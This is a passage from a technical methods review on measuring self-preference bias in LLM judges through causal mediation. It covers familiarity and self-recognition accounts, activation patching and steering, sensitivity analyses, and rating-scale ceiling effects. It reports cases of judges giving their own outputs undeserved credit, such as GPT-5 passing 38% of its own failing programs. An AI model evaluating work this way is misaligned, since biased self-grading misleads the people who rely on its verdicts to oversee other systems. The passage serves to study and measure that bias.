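A study of authorship needs several such checks because each detects a different fault. An experimenter can confirm that the edit changed the cues by training a classifier to tell the two authors apart and checking whether it assigns the rewrites to the intended author. People can compare the quality of originals and rewrites, as in the synonym experiment, and a program can confirm that answers or test results stay the same. Judges unrelated to either author can score both versions to show whether the edit changes scores across judges in general.

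Rewriting a response to change one attribute may also change others. To test for this, Reber and colleagues compare the scores of the original responses with their scores after two rewrites, one that changes the attribute and one that restores it. The scores should match if the rewriter changed only the attribute, but for one set of conversations rewritten for sentiment, they did not. They also suggest changing the mix of responses so that the attribute becomes more or less correlated with some other feature. If the estimated effect changes with the mix, the method has not removed that feature's influence.

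A placebo rewrite would test the direction problem more directly. The rewriter restates the judge's responses and the other model's responses, each in its original style. Neither edit should change the score. If one edit raises the score by 0.20 and the other leaves it unchanged, a double-rewrite estimate of 0.60 could contain an error of about 0.20.

The experiment should exclude responses with almost no style to change, such as one-word answers and bare numbers. A rewriter told to change their style can only add material that the original author would not have written. Reber and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o for more negative versions of neutral questions, and it produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size".

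## Familiarity, self-recognition and internal pathways as mediators

Experiments that hold quality fixed can measure how much extra credit a judge gives its own text, but they do not explain why. Two competing explanations are familiarity and self-recognition. Under the first, a judge favours text that it finds predictable, which includes its own. Under the second, a judge detects that it wrote the text and favours it for that reason. Each explanation proposes a mediator other than quality between authorship and the verdict.

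### The familiarity account

The familiarity of a response $t$ to judge $j$ is the average log-probability that the judge assigns to each token (a word or part of a word), given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$F_j(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_j(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}).$$

Values of $F_j$ closer to zero mean more predictable text. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is $\exp(-F_j)$, so low perplexity means high familiarity. The same response can be familiar to one judge and unfamiliar to another.

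Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this account on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. For each of six judges, they sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses and compared the judge's choices with the human votes. Most judges clearly preferred the more predictable response, and four did so more strongly than people did.

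Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own response from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own responses about as often as they chose other models'. Each judge's own responses were also more predictable to it, on average, than other models' responses. They conclude that self-preference is a preference for familiar text. If they are right, the controlled direct effect of authorship at a fixed level of familiarity would be about zero.

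There is little evidence for the judges that matter most. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight models in the study, but the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. Of the six judges they could analyse, only Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b had a marked self-preference, so there was little to explain in the other four. One of those four, oasst-pythia-12b, preferred predictable text more than people did, and its own text was more predictable to it, yet its self-preference was slightly negative.

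The measure of self-preference is also doubtful. It is the judge's rate of agreement with human votes for its own response, minus its rate of agreement with votes against that response. For GPT-4 this was 94.5% − 42.5%, or 0.52. Noise in individual human votes can produce a gap this large. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 95% of pairs and voters pick the better response 92% of the time. Voters would then choose GPT-4's response in 87.8% of pairs, close to the 87.6% in the data. GPT-4's response would still be better in 62% of the pairs where voters chose the other one. An unbiased judge that always picked the better response would therefore agree with only 38% of those votes and score 0.62 on this measure.

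### The self-recognition account

The main evidence for self-recognition as a mediator comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who found that training a model to recognise its own summaries also raised its preference for them. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a given summary already correlated with its preference for that summary (Kendall's tau of 0.41 on XSUM). When the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever XSUM summary was labelled as theirs. Swapping made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

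Chae and colleagues point out that familiarity cannot explain why a self label raises the score of an identical text. They see their label effects as broadly consistent with self-recognition, because the effects depend on whether the text is marked as the judge's own. However, this account requires both that authorship leads the judge to recognise the text and that recognition then changes the verdict. A label experiment tests only the second step, because the prompt names an author and the judge does not have to recognise the text.

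The clinical rankings are harder to reconcile with this account. If judges favour answers they recognise as their own but sometimes fail to recognise them, naming the model that wrote each answer should increase self-preference. Ansari and colleagues expected this, but self-preference fell slightly. Judges also favoured their sibling model's answers almost as much as their own. Familiarity explains this more easily than self-recognition does, since related models probably write alike. Naming the models may not have increased self-preference because judges do not always identify their own model correctly, or because the models' reputations offset any gain from recognition.

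### Where the two accounts predict different results

The accounts make different predictions whenever a text is familiar but not recognised, or the reverse.

| Comparison | Familiarity predicts | Self-recognition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's text that the judge finds very predictable | Extra credit | No extra credit, unless the judge mistakes it for its own |
| The judge's own text, predictable but unrecognised | Extra credit | No extra credit |
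| One text with a self label and then an other label | No difference | Higher score with the self label |

Pombal and colleagues ran an analysis close to the second comparison. They asked each of nine open-weight judges whether it had written each of its own outputs, and calculated the self-preference ratio separately for the outputs a judge recognised and those it did not. As before, a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In a separate analysis, they grouped outputs by perplexity. The last column gives the ratio for the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge.

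| Task | Recognised | Not recognised | Most predictable quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (IFEval) | 1.16 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 1.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

The code results favour self-recognition. Judges were lenient toward their own programs when they recognised them and strict when they did not. If familiarity alone explained the bias, the ratio would be near 1 among equally predictable programs, but it was 1.48 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). On the other two tasks, little self-preference remained among the most predictable outputs. The estimates for less predictable outputs are too imprecise to use; one interval on code runs from 0 to 44.

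This analysis did not randomise recognition, though. A program's apparent quality may make a judge more likely both to label the program as its own and to pass it. Some judges may also label nearly every program as their own, so the recognised and unrecognised groups may differ in which judges' work they contain.

Both accounts could also be right. A judge might recognise its own text because the text is predictable, so that authorship affects familiarity, familiarity affects recognition, and recognition affects the verdict. Holding familiarity fixed would then remove the bias, even though the bias reaches the verdict through recognition. Separating the routes would require estimating path-specific effects and making the assumptions they depend on.

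Familiarity explains other preferences only partly. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge compared answers in English and Chinese. Its preference correlated weakly with the difference in log perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4), and it still favoured English when that difference was the same.

Some judges may have no general preference for predictable text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training, as both writers and judges of short stories. Training made each family's stories much more familiar to that family's final model, but the judges barely changed. When a story was more predictable by one unit of log-probability per token, OLMo-2's final judge was about 7 percentage points more likely to call it better and Zephyr's was about 8 points less likely, though neither effect was statistically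 significant. Each judge read only the other family's stories, so the study tests for a preference for predictable writing, not self-preference.

### Likelihood in the four-family panel

Awuni and colleagues also measured familiarity in their panel by calculating the log-probability that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each response. The average per token was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest. Since $e^{0.69} \approx 2$, judges assigned about twice as much probability, on average, to tokens in their own family's responses as to tokens in the others.

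They then added this measure to a logistic regression that already controlled for the strength of each family, style and length. The new variable was the likelihood advantage, meaning the response's log-probability minus its opponent's, in standard deviations. The coefficient for sharing a family with the judge fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a reduction of

$$\frac{0.299 - 0.116}{0.299} = 61\%.$$

The remaining 0.116 was still significant (p = 0.006). Each standard deviation of likelihood advantage raised the log-odds of winning by 0.144.

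Awuni and colleagues call the 61% reduction in the family-preference coefficient descriptive, and they give two main reasons for not claiming that familiarity mediates 61% of family preference. In a linear model without interactions, the drop in the coefficient would equal the indirect effect. Here that would be 0.183 = 0.144 × 1.27, where 1.27 is how many standard deviations same-family responses are ahead in familiarity.

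### Why 61% is not a mediated share

The first reason is non-collapsibility, which means that coefficients in a logistic regression can change when the analyst adds a predictor that mediates nothing. Suppose that, whichever family wrote the response, half of a judge's comparisons involve a strong opponent and half a weak one. The table gives the response's chance of winning.

| Opponent | Response from another family | Response from the judge's family | Difference (points) | Coefficient (log-odds) |
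|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 50% | 40 | 2.20 |
| Weak | 50% | 90% | 40 | 2.20 |
| Both together | 30% | 70% | 40 | 1.69 |

Sharing a family does not affect the opponent's strength, so opponent strength cannot be a mediator. Adding it to the regression still raises the family coefficient from 1.69 to 2.20. The difference in percentage points stays at 40, so the change comes from the log-odds scale. A ratio of two logistic coefficients therefore mixes this change of scale with any real mediation.

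In the panel, this problem is probably tiny. Adding an unrelated predictor moves a logistic coefficient away from zero, so it cannot explain a fall in the coefficient. If the predictor's contribution to the log-odds has a small standard deviation $s$, the coefficient grows by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{1 + 0.35s^2}$. With $s = 0.144$, that factor is 1.004, an increase of less than half a percent.

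The second reason, a possible common cause, is more serious. Suppose a family's training makes its models tend to restate the question before answering it, and also makes the family's judge rate restatements highly. The judge assigns restatements a high likelihood because it would write them itself. In this case predictability has no effect on the verdict, but the family coefficient still shrinks when the analyst adds likelihood, because likelihood indicates which responses contain a restatement.

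In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's response began by saying it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5's simply listed some items. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own response. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may reward responses that follow their own policies. Such a policy would affect both GPT-4's responses and its judgments.

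Awuni and colleagues add that familiarity may capture quality that the judge values. If so, part of the 61% could be quality that their controls missed, and that part would not belong to the direct effect.

### Varying predictability while quality stays fixed

To settle the question, Awuni and colleagues propose an experiment that changes how predictable a response is without changing its quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build the material for one, using stories by Zephyr's final model. They required every less predictable story to score at least 3 out of 5 for coherence and completeness, with a median of at least 4. The two researchers rated the stories without knowing which was which. They tried three methods:

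- **Asking.** They told the model to write a response to which it would give a probability below 10%. The stories became no less predictable.
- **Raising the temperature.** They made the model's choice of words more random. This lowered predictability by 0.77 units per token, but the four stories they rated scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, against 5 for each ordinary story.
- **Selecting.** They paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The gap was only 0.18 units, and in the four widest pairs the less predictable stories scored 1, 2, 4 and 4.5.

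Both methods that changed predictability failed the quality test, so Nik Khah and Bahreini never showed the pairs to a judge. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they rated, so a judge with the same preference might be right about quality. Eight pairs from one small writer model do not show that the experiment is impossible, and the researchers suggest trying a stronger model or human stories with human ratings.

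A crossed design could relax the need for equal quality. An outside model would write two paraphrases of a response, A and B, such that judge 1 finds A more predictable and judge 2 finds B more predictable. The quantity of interest is

$$[Y_1(A) - Y_1(B)] - [Y_2(A) - Y_2(B)],$$

where $Y_j$ is judge $j$'s score. If A is simply better and both judges reward this equally, the difference cancels. The familiarity account predicts a positive result. Because neither judge wrote either paraphrase, correct self-recognition could not produce one, and asking the judges who wrote each text would reveal mistaken recognition. The paraphrases should differ only in small choices of wording, such as synonyms, since a larger difference in style could again appeal to a judge for reasons other than its predictability.

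### Mediation inside the network

Researchers can also treat part of the judge's computation as the mediator. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. The numbers these components produce are called activations.

Vig and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced this use of mediation analysis to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. The procedure for one component is as follows:

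1. Run the model on a prompt, such as one about a nurse, and record the component's activation.
2. Run it on a counterfactual prompt with "man" in place of "nurse", and record the activation again.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the activation with its value from the second run. The change in the output is the indirect effect through that component.
4. Run the second prompt with the activation held at its value from the first run. The change from the first run's output is the direct effect.

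If $x$ is the first prompt, $x'$ the second and $Z$ the activation, the effects are

$$\text{IE} = Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x, Z(x)), \qquad \text{DE} = Y(x', Z(x)) - Y(x, Z(x)).$$

These are Pearl's definitions, so the two effects need not add up to the total. The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) summarises the main finding, that the gender effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

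For a judge, the two prompts could show the same pair of responses in opposite orders, with the verdict as the outcome. Because the experimenter can set any activation and rerun the model, $Y(x', Z(x))$ is observable and the estimate does not depend on sequential ignorability. However, the edited run may combine activations that never occur together naturally.

A large indirect effect through a judge's activations does not show whether output quality justifies the judge's preference, because everything a blind judge does with a text passes through its activations. If an experimenter replaced every activation in one layer with those from another run, the verdict would change to that run's verdict and 100% of the effect would be indirect, whether the judge was rewarding accuracy or its own phrasing.

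### Position and length bias in 41 judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, applied these methods to 41 open-weight judges. They report that 82% (95% interval 81% to 84%) of the biased effect was indirect, meaning it reached the verdict through later components instead of going straight to the output. In separate calculations, feed-forward blocks carried 0.63 of the indirect effect and attention heads 0.39.

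These two shares add up to 1.02. They do not have to sum to one, because they come from separate decompositions, and a route through both an attention head and a feed-forward block can count towards each. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude only that the feed-forward share is larger.

The large indirect effect makes it harder to locate a bias by measuring what each component adds directly to the output, which is a common shortcut. Across the 41 judges, this measure correlated at only 0.31 with the effect of disabling the component.

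Disabling a few attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing a direction in the activations that tracked length changed the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection. The judges' agreement with human labels did not change.

All of these results concern position and length, not authorship. For self-preference, the study reports a win rate of 0.553 but does not analyze the internal pathway behind it. The 82% therefore does not measure how much of self-preference passes through some component, or how much of a raw gap comes from quality.

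Measuring quality from a judge's internal activations would also be difficult. On LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers look better on the surface, 50 judges' verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features. Activations can therefore contain information about quality that the verdict does not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram stress that their results do not show whether a judge used the information the classifier found, so an analyst who treated the classifier's output as the mediator could be measuring something that never affected the score.

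### Steering seven biases

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven judges on seven kinds of misleading cue, including length, claimed popularity and the author's stated identity. They examined the activations of three of the judges. For each cue, they compared activations with and without it and estimated a direction $v$ along which the cue moved them. They then changed the activation $h$ at one layer to

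$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ made the judge score a clean answer as if the cue were present, and a negative $\alpha$ brought the score of an answer with the cue close to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had less than half the effect of the matching one, so the biases overlap inside the judge but are not identical.

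This shows that moving activations along the direction is enough to change the score, but not that the cue normally works through that direction. Zixiang Xu and colleagues say that testing this would require mediation methods. They chose $\alpha$ to move the scores as far as possible while keeping the judge's output valid and its ranking of answers largely intact. A mediation experiment would instead set the activation to the value it takes without the cue and measure how much of the bias disappears.

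One of the seven cues is a stated author. Llama-3.1-8B's scores fell by 0.38 points on average, on a ten-point scale, when an answer carried a label such as "GPT-2:", but a label such as "GPT-4:" changed them by only about 0.01. This is an effect of reputation, since neither label names the judge.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) comes closer to authorship by steering judges' activations to reduce self-preference itself. It uses verdicts from uninvolved models to separate justified self-preference from unjustified self-preference. A full mediation test would go further by having the judge read the same response in its own style and in another model's, then swapping only the activations linked to recognition or familiarity. This test would still need a rewrite that changes the response's style without changing its quality.

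## Testing how far hidden confounding and bounded scales could change the answer

Dividing a raw gap into direct and indirect effects requires assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst supposes that an assumption fails by a stated amount and recalculates the effects. The analyst then finds how badly the assumption must fail before the conclusion changes, and judges whether a failure that large is plausible.

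The running example without an interaction illustrates each method. An analyst who assumes no hidden confounding divides the raw gap of 0.95 into a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of 0.55. Suppose also that each author wrote half the responses, and that the standard deviation is 1 both for quality around each author's mean and for scores around the regression line.

### Correlation between the errors

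Imai and colleagues start from the two linear regressions for quality and verdict, without the interaction term. A hidden variable that affects both quality and verdict makes the two errors, $e$ for quality and $u$ for the verdict, correlated. Sequential ignorability implies that their correlation, $\rho$, is zero. For any other value, the indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE}(\rho) = \frac{\beta\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\left\{\tilde\rho - \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\}.$$

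Here $\beta$ is the average quality gap between the authors, $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation of the errors from regressing the score on authorship alone, $\sigma_2$ is the standard deviation of $e$, and $\tilde\rho$ is the correlation between those regression errors and $e$. The analyst can estimate everything in the formula except $\rho$.

In the example, $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{0.55^2 + 1} = 1.14$ and $\tilde\rho = 0.55/1.14 = 0.48$. The formula reduces to $0.55 - \rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and the direct effect is 0.95 minus this value.

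| Error correlation | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.37 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The indirect effect is zero exactly when $\rho = \tilde\rho$. To make the correlation easier to interpret, Imai and colleagues write $\rho^2$ as the share of the unexplained variation in quality that the hidden variable accounts for, multiplied by the share of the unexplained variation in the verdict that it accounts for. If the two shares are equal, a hidden variable would have to account for 48% of each to remove the indirect effect, or 37% of each to remove the direct effect. A variable that accounts for less than 14% of either could not remove the direct effect, however much of the other it explained.

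The sign of the correlation matters as much as its size. If a judge scores hard prompts generously, as in the earlier example, the correlation is negative and the true direct effect is smaller than the estimate. In the experiment on news reports about the Ku Klux Klan, the estimated indirect effect was −0.51, and the true effect would be zero only if the correlation were −0.68. Imai and colleagues expect political ideology, the confounder they worry about most, to produce a positive correlation, which would make the true effect more negative than the estimate.

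Imai and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, the data are compatible with any correlation $\rho$ between −1 and 1 and with an indirect effect of any size, so collecting more data cannot narrow the range of possible correlations. Their method also covers only hidden variables that come before the treatment, such as prompt difficulty. It does not cover layout or length, because authorship affects them.

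*Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026) extends the method to non-normal errors and to interactions between treatment and mediator. The method still requires an error that adds to the outcome and stays the same when the mediator changes. Whole-number scores capped at 10 cannot satisfy this exactly, because a positive error cannot raise a score that is already 10.

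Pairwise verdicts on right and wrong answers need a different version of this analysis. *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* describes one for a binary mediator and a binary outcome. It uses three numbers: the hidden variable's effect on the log-odds of the outcome, the difference in the variable's average between the two mediator values in the control group, and how much that difference changes under treatment. For judges, the second number would describe how strongly the hidden variable is associated with correctness in the other model's answers, and the third how much that association changes in the judge's own answers.

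### A hidden feature with a stated value

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's bias formula replaces the correlation with quantities that are easier to discuss. Suppose some responses have a hidden feature that adds $\lambda$ points to the score, whoever wrote them. At a given level of measured quality, a share $p_1$ of the judge's own responses have the feature, and a share $p_0$ of the other model's do. The controlled direct effect is then too high by

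$$\text{bias} = \lambda\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

If a feature raises the score by 0.8 points and is 50 percentage points more common in the judge's own responses than in the other model's, it creates a bias of 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, which would account for the whole direct effect. A feature that raises the score by 0.5 points would have to be 80 percentage points more common to do the same. A feature that raises it by less than 0.4 points could not account for the whole effect alone, even if all of the judge's responses had it and none of the other model's did.

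If the hidden feature distorts only the relationship between quality and verdict, the raw gap remains correct, so any amount the analyst subtracts from the natural direct effect has to be added to the natural indirect effect. The indirect effect would then rise from 0.55 to 0.95.

The shares must refer to responses of equal measured quality, and restricting the comparison this way can create a difference between authors where none existed. Suppose both models answer the same prompts, half of which are hard. The stronger model's responses have quality 6 on 60% of hard prompts and 20% of easy ones, while the weaker model's have quality 6 on 20% of hard prompts and 60% of easy ones. Among responses of quality 6, hard prompts then account for 75% of the stronger model's and 25% of the weaker model's. A judge that adds 0.8 points for hard prompts would then appear to favour the stronger model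 by 0.40 points.

The analyst should subtract the bias only if the feature is an aspect of quality that the quality measure missed, such as a correct citation. If the feature is a style that the analyst does not count as quality, its influence on the judge is part of the direct effect.

*Oral health‐related behaviours do not mediate the effect of maternal education* applies the formula, taking plausible values for the hidden variable from earlier research and calculating what would invalidate the direct effect of a mother's schooling on her child's gum disease. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* extends such formulas to interventional effects when the treatment causes a measured confounder, as when authorship affects layout. The R package *CMAverse* implements VanderWeele's methods, and the R package *mediation* implements the error-correlation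 method, according to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*.

### E-values

Smith and VanderWeele introduced mediational E-values in 2019 to summarise robustness in one number. If $R$ is a direct or indirect effect expressed as a ratio of probabilities, with a value of at least 1, then

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

A hidden variable could explain away a direct effect only if its association with authorship (at equal quality) or with the verdict were at least as strong as $E$. Because the association with authorship is hard to imagine, Smith and VanderWeele also describe the hidden variable's strength by its association with the mediator. This version is an approximation, but it held in nearly all the cases they simulated.

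For a numerical score, a common approximation is $R \approx \exp(0.91d)$, where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. If the score has a standard deviation of 1, the direct effect of 0.40 gives $R = 1.44$ and $E = 2.2$.

E-values can mislead when a verdict is rare, because they depend on whether the ratio is calculated for that verdict or for its opposite. In the coding study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the tests that its own programs failed and 1.9% of those that other authors' programs failed. The ratio is 20 and the E-value is about 40, large enough to seem to rule out any realistic confounder. GPT-5 correctly identified 62.0% of its own failures and 98.1% of the others', which gives a ratio of 1.58 and an E-value of only 2.5.

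Both numbers describe the same requirement. Suppose GPT-5 passes a failed test only when the program has one kind of subtle flaw. To explain the result, that flaw would have to cause 38.0% of GPT-5's own failures and 1.9% of the others', a ratio of 20. The remaining failures would make up 62.0% and 98.1%, a ratio of 1.58. VanderWeele's bias formula gives a more stable answer because it uses the difference in frequency, which would have to be 36.1 percentage points whether we count failures with the flaw or without it.

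### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) measure the strength of a hidden variable by the variation it explains, and their method needs only the output of an ordinary regression. Let $f$ be the t-statistic of the authorship coefficient divided by the square root of the residual degrees of freedom. The robustness value is

$$\text{RV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right).$$

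The robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both authorship and the score that a hidden variable would have to explain to reduce the authorship coefficient to zero. In the example, authorship has a variance of 0.25, or 0.20 after accounting for quality, so $f^2 = 0.40^2 \times 0.20 = 0.032$ and the robustness value is 16%. The same calculation for the slope on quality, which determines the indirect effect, gives 42%. This is lower than the 48% from the error correlation because the two methods define the share of the verdict's variation differently.

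The assumption of equal shares is unrealistic for text. A hidden variable that explains a share $R_A^2$ of authorship removes the direct effect if it explains the following share of the scores:

$$R_Y^2 = \frac{f^2(1-R_A^2)}{R_A^2}.$$

An author's habits can nearly identify the author. If a group of hidden features explained 90% of the variation in authorship, it would have to explain only 0.4% of the remaining variation in scores to account for the effect. A robustness value of 16% may therefore look reassuring even when the effect could come from a modest amount of unmeasured merit present in nearly all of one model's responses.

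### Features that could be strong enough

Correctness is the clearest candidate for a hidden confounder when the quality measure is a general impression. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) checked judges' five-point ratings of answers known to be right or wrong. Judges without the correct answer to compare against gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a difference of 1.59. If the quality measure missed correctness, right answers would have to be only 25 percentage points more common in self-written text to create a false direct effect of 0.40 for such judges.

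Other candidates include completeness, the kind of evidence a response cites, and mentions of exceptions that a hurried rater would overlook.

Technical faults can be stronger than any of these because they may affect only one author's responses. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Turkish and English dataset for studying judges in which a length limit meant for the judges' verdicts was also applied to the models' answers. The limit cut one model's false answers to a few words. This produced a 32-point effect that passed statistical tests of robustness, although reading a few of the answers would have exposed the fault.

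The analyst can judge whether a hidden feature of the required strength is plausible by comparing it with measured ones. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity and adolescent mental health* left out each measured confounder in turn, recorded how far the effects moved, and treated those changes as a plausible range for the bias from an unmeasured confounder. A study of LLM judges could do the same with difficulty, topic and correctness.

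Cinelli and Hazlett's method allows a similar comparison. In the example, a hidden variable changes the direct effect by up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2 R_A^2}{1-R_A^2}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.20}}.$$

Suppose measured completeness explains 10% of the remaining variation in authorship and 5% of that in scores. A hidden merit that explained the same shares could lower the direct effect from 0.40 to 0.23, and one that explained twice as much of both could lower it to 0.05.

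Such comparisons depend on which features were measured. Researchers tend to measure what a program can count, such as words, headings and list items. The aspects of quality they miss are often harder to define and may matter more to the judge. Comparing a hidden flaw in reasoning with the number of headings would therefore make the result look more robust than it is.

### Bounds without a confounding parameter

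An analyst can calculate the range of effects that the data allow without guessing the strength of a hidden variable. This works best when both models answer every prompt and quality has few levels. If both responses to a prompt have the same quality, then $Y(1, M(0))$ is the score the judge gave its own response. It is unknown only for prompts on which quality differs, and there it must lie between the lowest and highest scores on the scale.

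Consider the earlier example in which the judge's model answered 80% of questions correctly and the other model 60%. The judge's own responses averaged 8 when correct and 5 when incorrect, and the other model's responses averaged 6.0 overall. Suppose both models were right on 60% of the questions, both were wrong on 20%, and only the judge's model was right on the remaining 20%. Suppose also that the average of 8 holds for both groups of correct answers. On a scale from 1 to 10,

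$$E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.6 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.2 \times s, \qquad 1 \leq s \leq 10,$$

where $s$ is the average score the judge would have given its own correct answers in the last group had they been wrong. The result lies between 6.0 and 7.8, so the natural direct effect lies between 0 and 1.8, and the natural indirect effect between −0.4 and 1.4. The mediation formula gave 0.8 and 0.6 because it assumed that $s$ was 5, the judge's average for its other wrong answers.

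The range narrows under the mild assumption that making a correct answer wrong never raises its score. Then $s$ cannot exceed 8, so both effects lie between 0 and 1.4. The raw gap of 1.4 could still be entirely merit, entirely bias, or a mix of the two.

Without that assumption, the width of the range is the share of prompts on which quality differs multiplied by the length of the scale, here 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. With a detailed quality measure, two responses almost never have the same quality, so the range is nearly as wide as the scale. These bounds are therefore useful for answer keys and yes-or-no criteria, but not for ratings of essays.

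### How a limited scale creates false self-preference

A maximum score can make two unbiased judges appear to favour their own work. Suppose a lenient judge adds two points to every response and a strict judge adds nothing. The lenient judge's own responses have a quality of 7, and the strict judge's have a quality of 9. The table gives the scores with no upper limit and with a maximum of 10.

| Judge | Lenient judge's model, no limit | Strict judge's model, no limit | Lenient judge's model, recorded | Strict judge's model, recorded |
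|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Strict | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

A difference-in-differences comparison takes the gap between the two models' scores under one judge and subtracts the gap under the other. Without the scale's 10-point limit, this gives (9 − 11) − (7 − 9) = 0. With the recorded scores, it gives (9 − 10) − (7 − 9) = +1. The limit cuts a point from the lenient judge's score for the other model, so the judge seems to favour its own. If the lenient judge's model were the stronger one, the same limit would produce −1, and the judge would seem biased against its own model.

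Real judges differ enough in severity for this to happen. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit in which every judge scored every essay repeatedly, found that severity varied by 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1000. Calibrating the judges against reference essays removed this offset but not the disagreements specific to each judge.

The bottom of a scale can also distort estimated effects. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how language models reinforce users' one-sided emotional attachment to them, reran its analysis with a second judge that rarely gave a score of 0. The average score in the control condition rose from 0.289 to 1.207, and the sign of the effect changed in 7 of 24 comparisons. The effects shrank or reversed mainly for Claude models, whose control scores had been the lowest. The ranking of the tested models barely changed (rank correlation 0.98), so rankings alone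 would not have revealed the problem.

A bounded scale can also create a false interaction between authorship and quality. If a judge adds one point to the score of each of its own responses on a scale that stops at 10, the recorded bonus is 1 at quality 7, 0.5 at quality 9.5 and zero at quality 10. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the judge doesn't favor its own responses when they are excellent.

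*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) made a difference-in-differences comparison in peer review, using LLM-assisted and human reviews of the same papers. On average, LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human reviews, by 0.340 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.244 for human-written ones, a difference of 0.096 (p = 0.058). Even if this difference were significant, it would be weak evidence of favouritism, because it could also arise if scores from LLM-assisted reviewers varied less and LLM-assisted papers were weaker.

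### Checking for floors and ceilings

The first check is to report how many scores are at either end of the scale, separately for each judge and author, and then see whether the effect persists away from the limits. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how an earlier score in the prompt influences a judge, did this on a five-point scale. Downward shifts tended to be larger near the top, but the ceiling could not fully explain them, because scores away from the top still shifted by an average of −0.227 (95% interval −0.343 to −0.098).

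Another option is a Tobit model, which treats a score at the limit as a sign that the underlying value $Y^*$ may lie beyond it:

$$Y = \min\{\max\{Y^*, L\}, U\},$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the ends of the scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used this model for survey answers. In one of its studies, the treatment raised the share of people choosing the highest answer by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than those from ordinary regression. The standard version assumes normally distributed errors, which is doubtful for judges that use only two or three numbers, as two of Chae and colleagues' judges did.

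Pass rates are bounded too, at 0% and 100%. Suppose a self label raises a weak model's pass rate from 50% to 60% and a strong model's from 90% to 93.1%. The increase is 6.9 percentage points larger for the weak model, yet the label multiplies the odds of passing by 1.5 in both cases. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews methods that compare ratios or odds for such outcomes. Researchers should choose between percentage points and odds before seeing the results, because an interaction can exist on one scale and not on the other. *Skewed Score* proposes studying judges' biases with Bayesian generalised linear models, which can handle both ratings and binary verdicts.

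### Placebo authors and negative controls

A placebo test applies the same analysis where the true effect should be zero. With several authors, the analyst can treat each other model in turn as the judge's own and re-estimate "self-preference" for it. If the real estimate is no larger than most of the placebo estimates, the judge probably has preferences that favour some authors over others, rather than a special preference for itself.

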